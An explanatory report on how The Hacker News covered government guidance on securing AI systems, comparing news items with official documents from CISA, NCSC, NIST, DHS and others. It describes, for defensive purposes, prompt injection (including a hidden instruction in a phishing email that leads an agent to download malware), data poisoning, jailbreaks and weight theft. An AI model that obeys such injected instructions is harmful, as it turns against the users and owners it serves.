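# Ravie Lakshmanan's Coverage of Government Guidance on Securing AI Systems

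## The reporter, the news site and the agencies

Ravie Lakshmanan covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, a trade news site. Since at least November 2023, the site has reported on government advice on securing artificial intelligence (AI). The advice covers how to build AI systems that attackers cannot easily subvert and how to run them safely. In 2026 it turned to AI agents, which take actions with software tools as well as answering questions. Most of the advice comes from security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and allied countries, though one warning came from China.

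The reports are short news items that typically condense an official document into a few hundred words, quote the agency behind it and end with related news. Many readers will read only the news item, so it matters how closely the item follows the document. It also matters who wrote the item, but there is less evidence about that than one might expect.

### Lakshmanan's career

Lakshmanan describes his training and jobs on an undated personal page. After a bachelor's degree in computer science at Amrita School of Engineering, he wrote software for Infosys, an IT services company, and for the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He also took a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science at Columbia University. He then reported on financial technology, cryptocurrencies and wealth management for the magazine *Financial Planning*, and built news products for the Indian site Scroll.in. When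 he wrote the page, he was covering security and privacy for The Hacker News and working as an analyst at Logically, where he studied misinformation and worked on open-source intelligence (research that relies on publicly available material). It is unclear whether he still works for Logically, but he was still writing for The Hacker News in May 2026.

Lakshmanan's listed projects include a spam filter, an image classifier and a neural network that summarises news articles. These are student-sized exercises and don't make him a specialist in AI security, but anyone who has trained a classifier has seen how much its behaviour depends on its training examples. Several of the attacks that worry governments exploit that dependence.

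Lakshmanan lists his interests as algorithmic accountability, fairness in "intelligent systems", and the overlap between technology, policy, security and user privacy. One article on his list looked at automated recruiting platforms and who is accountable for their decisions. The government documents that The Hacker News has reported on are mostly about security, meaning what an attacker can make a system do, rather than fairness, which is about how a system treats people when it works as its makers intended.

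His earlier work for the technology site The Next Web, from about 2019 and 2020, fits his stated interests. The site lists his stories on a breach at the retailer Macy's, 146 security flaws in apps preinstalled on Android phones, and Microsoft's promise to apply California's privacy law across the US. His other headlines there concern the doorbell company Ring's surveillance partnership with law enforcement and a flaw in Facebook's Messenger Kids that let children chat with adults unsupervised.

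Much of Lakshmanan's signed work at The Hacker News relays official announcements. The security company Silent Push keeps a list of press stories that includes three of his from May 2025: US sanctions on a firm called Funnull over romance scams, an FBI alert to law firms about a phishing campaign, and US charges against a Yemeni man over ransomware. None of them is about AI, but they suggest that he routinely turns government announcements into news stories.

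### Who wrote the reports

On its *Prompt Injection* page, The Hacker News calls itself the "#1 Trusted Cybersecurity News Platform" and claims more than 5.8 million followers. Both claims are the site's own marketing, but the follower count gives some idea of its reach.

The site's AI coverage is hard to credit to Lakshmanan. A repost of The Hacker News' *NIST Warns of Security and Privacy Risks from Rapid AI System Deployment* (2024) preserves the original byline, "Newsroom", while the site's own listing for the report gives only a date and a headline. The site's listings for The Hacker News' *U.S. Government Releases New AI Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) and for a March 2026 report on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, also name no author. The earliest report survives in a security firm's news index as Vumetric's *U.S., U.K.,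 and Global Partners Release Secure AI System Development Guidelines* (2023), again without an author. The Hacker News (2025) described new defences in Google's Chrome browser and cited the UK's cybersecurity agency near the end, but that story has no confirmed byline either.

One report carries Lakshmanan's name, a weekly bulletin published on 21 May 2026 (Lakshmanan, 2026). The second of its at least twenty items covers new UK guidance on AI agents in three sentences.

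| Date | Headline | Official document | Byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | U.S., U.K., and Global Partners Release Secure AI System Development Guidelines | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from UK, US and partner agencies | None confirmed |
| 8 January 2024 | NIST Warns of Security and Privacy Risks from Rapid AI System Deployment | US classification of attacks on AI systems | Newsroom |
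| 30 April 2024 | U.S. Government Releases New AI Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure | US guidelines for infrastructure operators; also a joint information sheet on deploying AI | None confirmed |
| December 2025, on or after the 8th | Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome… | None as main subject; cites the UK agency on prompt injection | None confirmed |
| 14 March 2026 | OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration | Chinese warning about OpenClaw | None confirmed |
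| 21 May 2026 | "Agentic AI security warning" (item in a weekly bulletin) | UK guidance on AI agents | Ravie Lakshmanan |

"Newsroom" is a collective byline, so Lakshmanan may or may not have written what appears under it. The site had named him before. The Cyber Post, which carried *Chinese Hackers Backdoored MiMi Chat App to Target Windows, Linux, macOS Users*, reposted stories from 2022 with his name on some and "The Hacker News" on others.

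The wording is weak evidence that Lakshmanan also wrote the other reports. Those of January 2024, April 2024, December 2025 and March 2026 all introduce related news with "The development comes as" or "The development arrives", and his signed bulletin also uses the first phrase. The similarity could come from a single writer, a house style or one editor working on everyone's copy. It is safest to attribute the bulletin to Lakshmanan and the other five reports to the site.

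The news site covered the guidance quickly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, posted its notice of the 2023 guidelines on 26 November, and the site's report followed the next day. The April 2024 report also appeared the day after the US announcement. A day gives a reporter little time to work through a technical document. The site's report on the OpenClaw warning came a day after ForkLog's *China's Cyber Centre Warns of OpenClaw Risks Amidst National Surge* (2026).

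### The agencies

Seven bodies account for most of the official advice in these reports.

- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps US government bodies and the operators of services such as power and water to defend their networks.
- DHS, the Department of Homeland Security, is the US cabinet department to which CISA belongs.
- The NSA, or National Security Agency, collects foreign electronic intelligence for the US and also protects the government's most sensitive systems.
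- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards and reference works for the US and does not police their use.
- The NCSC, or National Cyber Security Centre, advises the British public, companies and government on cybersecurity, and is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.
- ASD, the Australian Signals Directorate, is Australia's electronic intelligence agency, and its Australian Cyber Security Centre publishes advice on defence.
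- CNCERT, the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team, handles computer security emergencies for China and warns the public about them.

The Western agencies often publish together, with varying partners. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) involved agencies from 18 countries, including Chile, Estonia and Germany. Later joint documents came from a smaller group, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* names six agencies from those five countries, including both CISA and the NSA from the US. NSA (2026) announced that guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

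The item in Lakshmanan's bulletin three weeks later was about a different, shorter document that the NCSC had published itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes it as a summary of the Five Eyes document. Agencies often reissue each other's advice, so a headline about "new guidance" may refer to something that has been public for weeks in a longer form.

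### Guidance, a taxonomy and a warning

The agencies expect different things of readers from one official document to another, which is easy to miss in a news item with room for only a few lines on each.

Most of these documents are voluntary guidance. In its notice of the 2023 guidelines, CISA (2023) offered "suggestions and mitigations" to help people make informed decisions. It addressed them mainly to providers of AI systems, including those who build on somebody else's model, but urged managers and others to read them too. Companies can legally ignore such advice, though The Hacker News (2023) used the word "requiring" to describe the same guidelines, which could give readers the opposite impression. The DHS document of April 2024 is also guidance, but for a narrower audience. ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) gives its title as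 *Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*.

NIST's January 2024 document is a taxonomy of known attacks on AI systems. It sorts the attacks into classes and names each one, so that researchers and engineers use the same terms to mean the same things. The document sets no requirements and is useful to defenders chiefly as a list of what might go wrong. NIST noted that robust defences were lacking for much of what it described. The taxonomy is part of a wider NIST programme, described in *Cybersecurity, Privacy, and AI*, on how the spread of AI changes existing security and privacy risks.

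In March 2026, CNCERT issued a warning about one product, OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CNCERT objected, among other things, to the software's weak default settings. A warning about a single product can be far more concrete than general guidance, down to which network port to close, but it goes out of date sooner because part of it lapses once the developers change the defaults. The warning was only advice, but the same report mentions that Chinese authorities had moved to restrict state-run enterprises and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers. Staff there would have had to obey that restriction whatever they thought of the warning.

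### The terms

"Secure by design" means that the maker builds security into a product from the start and takes responsibility for it, so the customer doesn't have to add it later. For example, a company following this principle would ship each home router with its own random password, instead of using the password "admin" and including a leaflet that advises the owner to change it. In the NCSC announcement of the 2023 guidelines, Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, described the principle as "protecting customers at each step" of design and development.

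Adversarial machine learning is the general term for attacks that exploit weaknesses particular to systems that learn from data. In the standard example, a human driver still recognizes a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but a car's image classifier may mistake it for a speed limit sign. The flaw lies in how the model learned to tell signs apart, and the attacker exploits it without breaking into a computer or stealing a password. The usual remedy of patching faulty code may therefore not be available.

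In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, corrupting the training data or the user feedback that a model keeps learning from. A spam filter like the one on Lakshmanan's project list learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or ordinary mail. If a spammer adds enough advertisements labelled as ordinary mail, the filter learns to let similar ones through. It will keep doing so until somebody notices and retrains it on clean data.

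Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and it needs no access to the training data. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chatbot, for instance telling a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund. The indirect form is more insidious because the attacker hides the text in something the model will later read for an innocent user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) mentions emails, documents and calendar invitations as hiding places.

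Prompt injection works because a language model processes its owner's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) treats this as a basic limitation of current models, and an NCSC official whom The Hacker News quoted in December 2025 took the same view.

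Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A company that rents out access to a model can screen customers' requests and ban those who misuse it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without those controls, and the company can't take it back. Some developers publish their weights, so they don't need to keep them secret, but someone could still tamper with a copy and pass it on.

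The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes AI agents as relying on language models to "autonomously reason, plan, make decisions and take actions". An agent might monitor an inbox, answer routine messages and open attachments. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example of prompt injection against such an agent, an attacker sends a phishing email containing hidden instructions, and the agent reads them and downloads malware. Hidden instructions would often cause an ordinary chatbot only to give a misleading answer, but an agent has permission to act. Google, writing about agents that browse the web, lists unwanted financial transactions and data theft among the possible results.

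## November 2023 to January 2024: the first international guidelines and a US list of attacks

### What the guidelines recommend

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, and less than four weeks later the NCSC and CISA published their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Another 21 agencies and ministries signed, for a total of 23 bodies from 18 countries. The NCSC noted in *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* that every member of the G7 had joined, and SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) noted that China had not. Sixteen companies and research groups, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also contributed to the guidelines, and some of them were among the firms the advice was meant for.

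The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) hosts the full text. The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning of every kind, from a spam filter to a chatbot, but not programs that follow hand-written rules. They mainly address "providers", organisations that put an AI system into service under their own name. Customers usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks, so the agencies want the provider of each component to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain and to warn them about any risk it can't remove.

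An online furniture shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about orders might rent a language model from a larger firm, access it through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and connect it to the order database. The shop would then be both a provider to its customers and a user of the larger firm's model.

At the design stage, the shop first checks that AI is the right tool for the job. It then models the threats by working out who might attack the chatbot and what would happen to customers if they succeeded. Before choosing a model firm, it checks the firm's security. Because the chatbot passes customers' words to an outside company, the shop might make people log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. It also restricts what the chatbot can do, so the bot might be able to look up a logged-in customer's order, for example, but not issue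 refunds.

During development, the shop holds the model's supplier to the same standards as its other software suppliers and has an alternative ready in case that supplier falls short. It documents the model and the instructions it has written for the chatbot, and keeps earlier versions so it can restore a sound one after a break-in. It treats the chat logs as sensitive data. The agencies also mention "technical debt", shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They expect a lot of it in AI because developers work fast and have few settled protocols.

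Before deployment, the shop has testers attack the chatbot (red teaming) and tells customers about the chatbot's known limits. It watches for people who use long series of queries to copy the model or extract confidential data. It also writes an incident plan, assuming an incident will happen, and keeps offline backups. The model firm handles some measures at this stage, such as sharing cryptographic hashes of its model files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if someone has altered the file.

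Once the chatbot is running, the shop logs what customers type, within the limits of privacy law, and watches the answers for sudden or gradual changes. When the model firm releases a major update, the shop tests the chatbot again as if it were a new product, because a different model can respond differently to the same instructions. The agencies suggest that the model firm help by offering previews and numbered versions of its API. They also want both companies to share what they learn and let outside researchers look for flaws.

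Much of this is ordinary software security, and SiliconANGLE's reviewer called the document "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" but still found it useful. Less of the advice is specific to machine learning, but a conventional security team could easily miss that part. Such a team might not think to retest an application whose own code hasn't changed, or to treat a downloaded model file as untrusted code.

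### The report of 27 November 2023

The Hacker News summarized the document in a few hundred words, drawing largely on the agencies' announcements. Its first quotation comes from CISA's notice, and its explanation of "secure by design" comes from the NCSC's press release. It quotes only one sentence from the guidelines themselves, which names two kinds of attack.

| Reported by The Hacker News | Found in the guidelines |
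|---|---|
| The UK, the US and partners from 16 other countries issued the guidelines | Yes |
| Four stages, from secure design to secure operation and maintenance | Yes |
| "Requiring" organisations to model threats and safeguard supply chains and infrastructure | All three measures, but as voluntary advice |
| Prompt injection and data poisoning as examples of attacks | Yes, in the sentence quoted |
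| Adequate testing before public release | Security testing only; safety and fairness tests are "out of scope" |
| Guardrails against bias and discrimination | No; the guardrails in the text are a security measure |
| Methods for consumers to identify AI-generated material | No |
| A bug bounty system (rewards for people who report flaws) | No; the nearest measure is consent for researchers to find and report flaws |

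The first four rows are accurate, apart from one word, but they would not help the furniture shop much. Advice such as "safeguard their supply chains" is too vague for a developer to act on. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from new global AI security guidelines*, a longer article for a similar readership, included the advice to isolate imported code, restrict what AI components can do and monitor what users type. It also quoted the passage on who is responsible for security along the supply chain. On that point, The Hacker News had only CISA's phrase about "ownership of security outcomes for customers", which few readers would recognise as a division of responsibility between companies.

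The word "requiring" may partly reflect how the agencies write. They phrase most of their measures as statements about what the reader does ("You document…", "You release…"). Chris Hughes, an adviser at the security company Endor Labs who also held a fellowship at CISA, stressed in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* that the document was "just a recommendation" and guessed that it used "should" 51 times. He was right that it was a recommendation, though "should" appears only about a dozen times in the full text. The agencies do suggest that companies *require* certain standards of their suppliers, but that requirement would be a term in a contract between two firms rather than a government rule.

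Among other outlets, Insurance Journal (2023), drawing on Reuters, called the agreement non-binding and said it did not address which uses of AI are appropriate or how developers gather their data. The Record's *AI systems 'subject to new types of vulnerabilities'* (2023) covered the launch in London, where the minister Jonathan Berry said the British government had no immediate plan to legislate on AI security and was working on a voluntary code.

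### How two documents became one

The last four rows of the table come from a passage where The Hacker News moved from the guidelines to a different document without naming it. The Hacker News wrote that the guidelines "build upon" US efforts to manage AI risks, and listed testing, guardrails against bias and the identification of AI-generated material. The next sentence begins with "The commitments", although the article had not mentioned any.

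These were promises that seven AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023, and that eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, had made in September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The fourth is to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to add AI to existing bounty schemes. The fifth is to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images. The seventh concerns research on bias, discrimination and privacy.

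The reporter probably worked from the White House's summary of the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The summary describes a reporting mechanism that lets companies have flaws "found and fixed quickly", and The Hacker News wrote "found and fixed swiftly".

The documents were indeed linked. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W wrote on the NCSC's blog that the guidelines "build upon" the US commitments, and CISA described the guidelines as "complementing" them. But the documents differ in scope. The guidelines are for anyone who provides a machine learning system. The commitments were made by 15 companies, and where they mention particular models, they cover only generative ones more powerful than any then on the market. The guidelines therefore apply to the furniture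 shop, but the commitments don't. If its manager took the news item at face value, the shop might set up a bug bounty in the belief that 18 countries had asked for one, which would be harmless. It would be more harmful for the shop to assume that those countries had dealt with bias.

At least one reader merged the guidelines with the US commitments. HEAL Security, which circulates cybersecurity news for healthcare, published a one-paragraph summary that credits The Hacker News. The summary presents "robust methods for identifying AI-generated material" as part of the guidelines' strategy and does not mention the US commitments.

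Kevin Surace, chair of the security company Token, made the same mistake that day when he told SiliconANGLE that the guidelines addressed bias and "methods for consumers to identify AI generated materials". His wording is very close to that of The Hacker News, though he may have got it from somewhere else. The mistake was avoidable, since TechRepublic listed the voluntary commitments by name as a separate document with which the guidelines align.

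### Were the guidelines too vague?

Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the software security company AppOmni, liked the project but found the result "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". In CPO Magazine's *US, UK Lead 18 Nations in Adoption of AI Security Guidelines*, he said the document would help organisations that didn't know where to start, but not those with decent security already. (TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say* attributes part of that remark to Hughes, but CPO Magazine includes it in a longer quotation from Thacker.) Thacker also complained that the agencies touched on prompt injection only once and left out both misconfigured software and the risks of giving a language model access to tools and plugins.

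Thacker was right about prompt injection. The term appears once in the full text, in a list of examples, and the agencies don't explain how such an attack works or how to limit it. The other two complaints are a little harsh. The agencies never use the word "misconfiguration", but they do ask for secure default settings. They also recommend restricting the actions an AI component can trigger, which is sensible protection for a model with tools, but they don't connect that advice to prompt injection. The furniture shop's developers could read all 20 pages without learning that a customer might type an instruction the chatbot would obey, or why that makes its power to issue refunds a risk.

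Hughes defended the document, telling CPO Magazine that it addresses risk "from a high-level perspective" and refers readers to other guidance for depth. But Hughes wanted more on open-source components, and told TechFinitive that the biggest problem was getting anyone to follow voluntary advice.

The defence works for most of the document, since guidelines that cover every kind of machine learning can't describe every attack on each, and the agencies do append a long reading list. It works less well for prompt injection, because the NCSC had already warned in August 2023, as The Record noted, that language models may be inherently unable to tell instructions from data. Even a high-level document had room for one sentence saying so. The Hacker News did report the document's only mention of prompt injection.

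### NIST's taxonomy and the report of January 2024

The reading list includes a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST announced the finished first edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), on 4 January 2024, and The Hacker News reported it four days later. The Hacker News article lists the same four classes of attack as NIST's news release but omits the release's examples.

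- **Evasion.** The attacker alters the input to a finished system. For instance, false lane markings might make a driverless car veer off the road.
- **Poisoning.** The attacker corrupts the training data, perhaps by slipping so much foul language into conversation records that a chatbot picks it up as a normal way to address customers.
- **Privacy.** The attacker tries to learn something sensitive about the system or its training data, for example by asking a chatbot many questions and piecing the answers together.
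- **Abuse.** The attacker plants false information in a legitimate source, such as a web page, that the system later absorbs.

The Hacker News described the third class, privacy attacks, as "posing questions that circumvent existing guardrails", whereas the attacker in NIST's example asks "numerous legitimate questions". Some attackers do extract data by getting around a chatbot's rules, and the taxonomy covers them too. But the difference matters because a company that screens only for forbidden questions would miss an attacker who asks legitimate ones.

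The report also explained the danger differently from the taxonomy. It attributed the security and privacy challenges to "increased deployment" of AI in its opening sentence and to "rapid" deployment in its headline. Vassilev and colleagues attributed them to machine learning's "data-driven approach", in the sentence just before the one the report quoted from the taxonomy's summary. Wider use gives attackers more targets and makes a failure more damaging, but deploying AI slowly and carefully would not remove the underlying weakness.

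Lakshmanan's four classes of attack follow a simplification made by NIST's press office. In the document itself, Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They then sort attacks by several other features, including the attacker's goal. Abuse, the fourth class, is one of those goals, and SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* explained that it applies only to generative AI. Direct and indirect prompt injection, the main methods of attacking a deployed language model, have their own chapters but are not among the four classes. The Hacker News mentioned prompt injection once, as a cause of privacy breaches.

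Lakshmanan also included the report's three levels of attacker knowledge, which the press release does not spell out. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can only use it as a customer would, like an outsider typing messages into the furniture shop's chatbot. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a copy of the model's weights but not the data behind them. Researchers study white-box attacks mostly to see how a system performs in the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface.

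The report doesn't mention how little effort an attack can take. In NIST's release, co-author Alina Oprea said that most of the attacks were "fairly easy to mount", and that an attacker could poison a model by controlling a few dozen training samples. That is probably more useful than the names of the attack classes to someone deciding whether to worry.

The article ends, as NIST's release does, by quoting Apostol Vassilev, the NIST computer scientist who led the work. He said that securing AI algorithms involved unsolved theoretical problems, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such a proof for the machine learning algorithms in common use, and some researchers have proved limits on how well popular defences can work. Developers therefore adopt a defence because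 it seems to hold up in practice, and a new attack may defeat it. Defences can still be useful, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss mitigations for each main type of attack, but The Hacker News reported only that robust ones were lacking.

### The 2025 edition

NIST replaced the taxonomy in March 2025. The new version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), added an index that gives each attack a number, as well as authors from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Prompt injection is NISTAML.018, for instance, and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. According to *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), the numbers let people refer to a particular attack precisely and help companies build products that check for compliance.

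Of the four classes in The Hacker News's January 2024 report, the fourth, "abuse", changed most. The new edition replaces it with "misuse", which Vassilev defines as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, for example by talking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions that its developer had tried to block. Planting false information on a web page, which the earlier class covered, now fits better under indirect prompt injection.

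The 2025 edition also has sections on benchmarks for measuring these weaknesses and on AI agents, although Vassilev cautioned that security research on agents was "still in its early stages".

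## April 2024 to May 2025: critical infrastructure, deployment and training data

### The guidelines for critical infrastructure

On 29 April 2024 DHS published 28 pages of AI guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, as an executive order of October 2023 had required. US policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, dams, health care, banking and water.

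The order had also given nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the sectors they oversee. CISA compared their assessments, which listed more than 150 uses of AI. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, most of the common uses involved predictive AI, and operators had mainly added AI to work that was already partly automated.

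CISA sorted the risks into three kinds, which SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* defines in full. For illustration, an imaginary water company uses one model to forecast the town's water use for the next day and another to check sensor readings for contamination.

- **Attacks using AI.** A criminal uses a language model to write a convincing email to a control room engineer and obtains a password.
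- **Attacks on AI systems.** Someone feeds false readings to the contamination detector, which then treats polluted water as normal.
- **Failures in design and implementation.** Nobody attacks anything, but the forecasting model has learned only from wet summers. It underestimates demand in a drought and the tanks run low.

To deal with these risks, DHS borrowed four functions from NIST's 2023 risk management framework. Under "govern", the water company would make a senior manager accountable for the safety and security of its AI. To "map" its risks, it would list where it uses AI, what depends on each model and which parts a vendor controls. It would "measure" them by comparing forecasts with actual water use and counting the contamination events that the detector missed. To "manage" them, it would act on the results. It might have an engineer approve any unusual pumping plan, and keep a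 way to switch the model off and run the pumps by hand.

Measuring AI risk is hard, and DHS was asking each operator to do it when no federal agency had done so for a whole sector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covered all 17 of the agencies' risk assessments (one for each sector and one for elections). None measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Only one estimated likelihood, and ten did not try to match remedies to risks. The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data, and GAO added that DHS had not asked for likelihood in its template.

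Joseph Thacker, who had found the 2023 guidelines vague, made a similar complaint about these. In SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA’s new AI guidelines*, he called the strategic advice useful but asked for configuration checklists, code samples and model designs that operators could copy. Several governments later wrote more specialised advice for the same readers in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

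### Deploying AI Systems Securely

On 15 April, the NSA (2024) announced guidance that offers operators some technical detail. It is mainly for defence companies and the owners of national security systems. The NSA wrote it with six other agencies from the Five Eyes countries, and it expands on the last two stages of the 2023 guidelines, deployment and operation.

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run, on their own premises or in a private cloud, an AI system somebody else built. The agencies exclude organisations that only use a system somebody else runs, so most of what the furniture shop does is not covered, since it rents its model through an API. The water company is covered if it buys a contamination detector and runs it on its own servers.

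The agencies start with the network around the model, because organisations usually install AI in an existing network and an attacker can reach the model through any weakness there. They want one person to be accountable for the security of both. They advise organisations to run the model in an isolated container or virtual machine and to set the firewall to allow only connections on an approved list. If the model is compromised, the damage is then less likely to spread to the rest of the network. The agencies also recommend a "zero trust" approach, in which defenders assume that an intruder has already got in or eventually will.

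A model is software and can contain malicious code, so it is important to check where it came from. The agencies tell organisations not to run an imported model on their main network right away. Staff should first inspect it in a separate development area and, if a suitable scanner exists, scan it. They should also ask the developer for a threat model and, where possible, a list of the training data. Once they accept a version, they should store a copy and its hash.

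The agencies call model weights "the essence of the AI system". A thief who copies them gets the benefit of the computing power, data and research that went into training without paying for it. The weights should therefore be encrypted and stored apart from other files, with the keys in a special hardware device, and access to the weights should require two people. An API should return no more than the task requires, because detailed answers can help an attacker reconstruct sensitive training data (model inversion). For a small contamination detector, secret alteration may be a much more serious threat than theft, and the agencies say organisations should adapt the measures to the threats they face.

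Access controls limit what an attacker can do with one stolen account. An engineer who only reads forecasts doesn't need to change the model, so the engineer's account shouldn't allow it. The agencies want administrators, who can change the model, to use dedicated workstations and phishing-resistant logins.

Outside auditors and testers look for weaknesses that the organisation's own staff have missed. Logs help staff notice an attack in progress and work out afterwards what happened. A burst of repetitive queries, for example, may mean that somebody is probing the model automatically. The agencies want logs to record inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors in a form that nobody can alter later.

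Prompt injection comes up once, in brackets, as an example of the malicious input that organisations should try to filter out.

### How the April 2024 report is built

The Hacker News (2024) covered both documents in 18 paragraphs, counting the list of four functions as part of the paragraph that introduces it.

| Subject | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| DHS guidelines | 7 |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | 4 |
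| Link between the advice and the attacks | 1 |
| Recent attacks and research | 6 |

Including the deployment guidance helped readers. It was more practical than the DHS guidelines, but Industrial Cyber, SC Media, SecurityWeek and Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* all covered the guidelines without mentioning it.

The seven paragraphs on DHS are accurate and include the three kinds of risk, in one long sentence, and all four functions. The report quotes DHS's advice that operators "understand where these dependencies on AI vendors exist", but a cut leaves "these dependencies" unexplained. Duo quoted the missing part, in which DHS says that vendors "will also play a major role" in keeping AI systems safe and that some of the guidelines apply to them too. Without it, the advice seems to be for operators alone.

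One of the four paragraphs on deployment introduces the document, and two quote consecutive sentences from its introduction about why attackers want AI systems. The remaining one contains all the recommendations, in a single sentence that lists nine measures without giving reasons. NSA and its partners treat a robust architecture and hardened configurations as parts of securing the environment, so there are only seven separate measures. The list also omits the document's scope, so the furniture shop's manager could worry about model weights that the shop doesn't have.

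Four of the 18 paragraphs give advice to operators, or five counting one that mentions secure by design in passing. Six cover attacks and research. One of these is about a flaw in Keras 2, a software library for building neural networks, that could let an attacker tamper with a popular model and redistribute it. Four concern prompt injection and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety rules. The last describes research in which AI agents exploited already public security flaws.

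There is a good case for including this material, because official guidance is abstract and busy operators may not see why they should inspect a model before running it. The Keras flaw is a brief, concrete example of why. The research on agents supports DHS's warning about attacks using AI and suggests that operators have less time than they thought to fix a flaw once it becomes public. Leaving this material out might have made the report a more complete summary, but also less likely to change what anyone does.

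The Hacker News never connects particular attacks to particular measures. In the paragraph linking the two, it says only that poor security can have severe consequences. The deployment guidance recommends filtering inputs to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and updating software so that attackers can't use known flaws. Both measures are missing from the list of nine, even though the attacks they address fill most of the last third of the report.

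The jailbreaks are also the least relevant part for these readers. Most infrastructure operators who used AI at the time used it for prediction, and a demand forecasting model has no safety rules to bypass. DHS did expect generative AI to spread, and criminals can use a jailbroken chatbot to write phishing emails, so the subject is relevant, but it didn't need four paragraphs. The Hacker News also presents a jailbreak as one kind of prompt injection, which blurs a useful distinction. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in indirect prompt injection, so a company would look for the two in different places.

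Two of those paragraphs would have been enough to explain seven or eight of the measures and the reason for each. SecurityWeek covered only the DHS guidelines, which left room to define the three kinds of risk properly, but it gave no example of an attack.

### The May 2025 guidance on data

Thirteen months after the deployment guidance, most of the same agencies, but not Canada's, published a companion document, *AI Data Security*. The text, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) hosts, groups the dangers into three areas.

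The data supply chain is everything that happens to data before an organisation uses it. Many large datasets are collections of links to material on other people's websites, and that material can change after the dataset's curator has checked it. The agencies estimate that an attacker could often gain enough control to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Crowd-sourced sites have a similar weakness, since a published copy may include false edits that volunteers haven't yet corrected. The agencies cite an analysis which estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to this. Data gathered by crawling the web at large has no curator to check it. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data for now if they lack the resources to examine it.

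Maliciously modified data includes poisoned training examples and planted falsehoods. The remedies include removing suspicious outliers before training and adding enough good examples to outnumber the bad ones, which works only if there are few bad ones. Another is to have several different models vote, in the hope that the poison has affected only some of them. Despite its name, this part of the document also covers honest mistakes, such as missing labels and duplicates, and bias in the statistical sense of systematic inaccuracy.

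Data drift happens without an attacker, when the world changes and the model's training data no longer resembles it. If a large housing estate opens, for example, the water company's forecasts will get worse until somebody retrains the model. The agencies suggest telling drift from an attack by its speed, since drift tends to be slow and an attack sudden. That is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong. Their own list of causes of drift includes a change of units from miles to kilometres, which would disrupt a model overnight, and a patient attacker could poison data slowly.

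The agencies recommend ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources, and record where data came from and how it has changed.
2. Check with hashes that data has not changed in storage or on the way.
3. Sign the original data digitally, and have anyone who revises it sign the revision.
4. Process data on trusted systems that isolate sensitive work.
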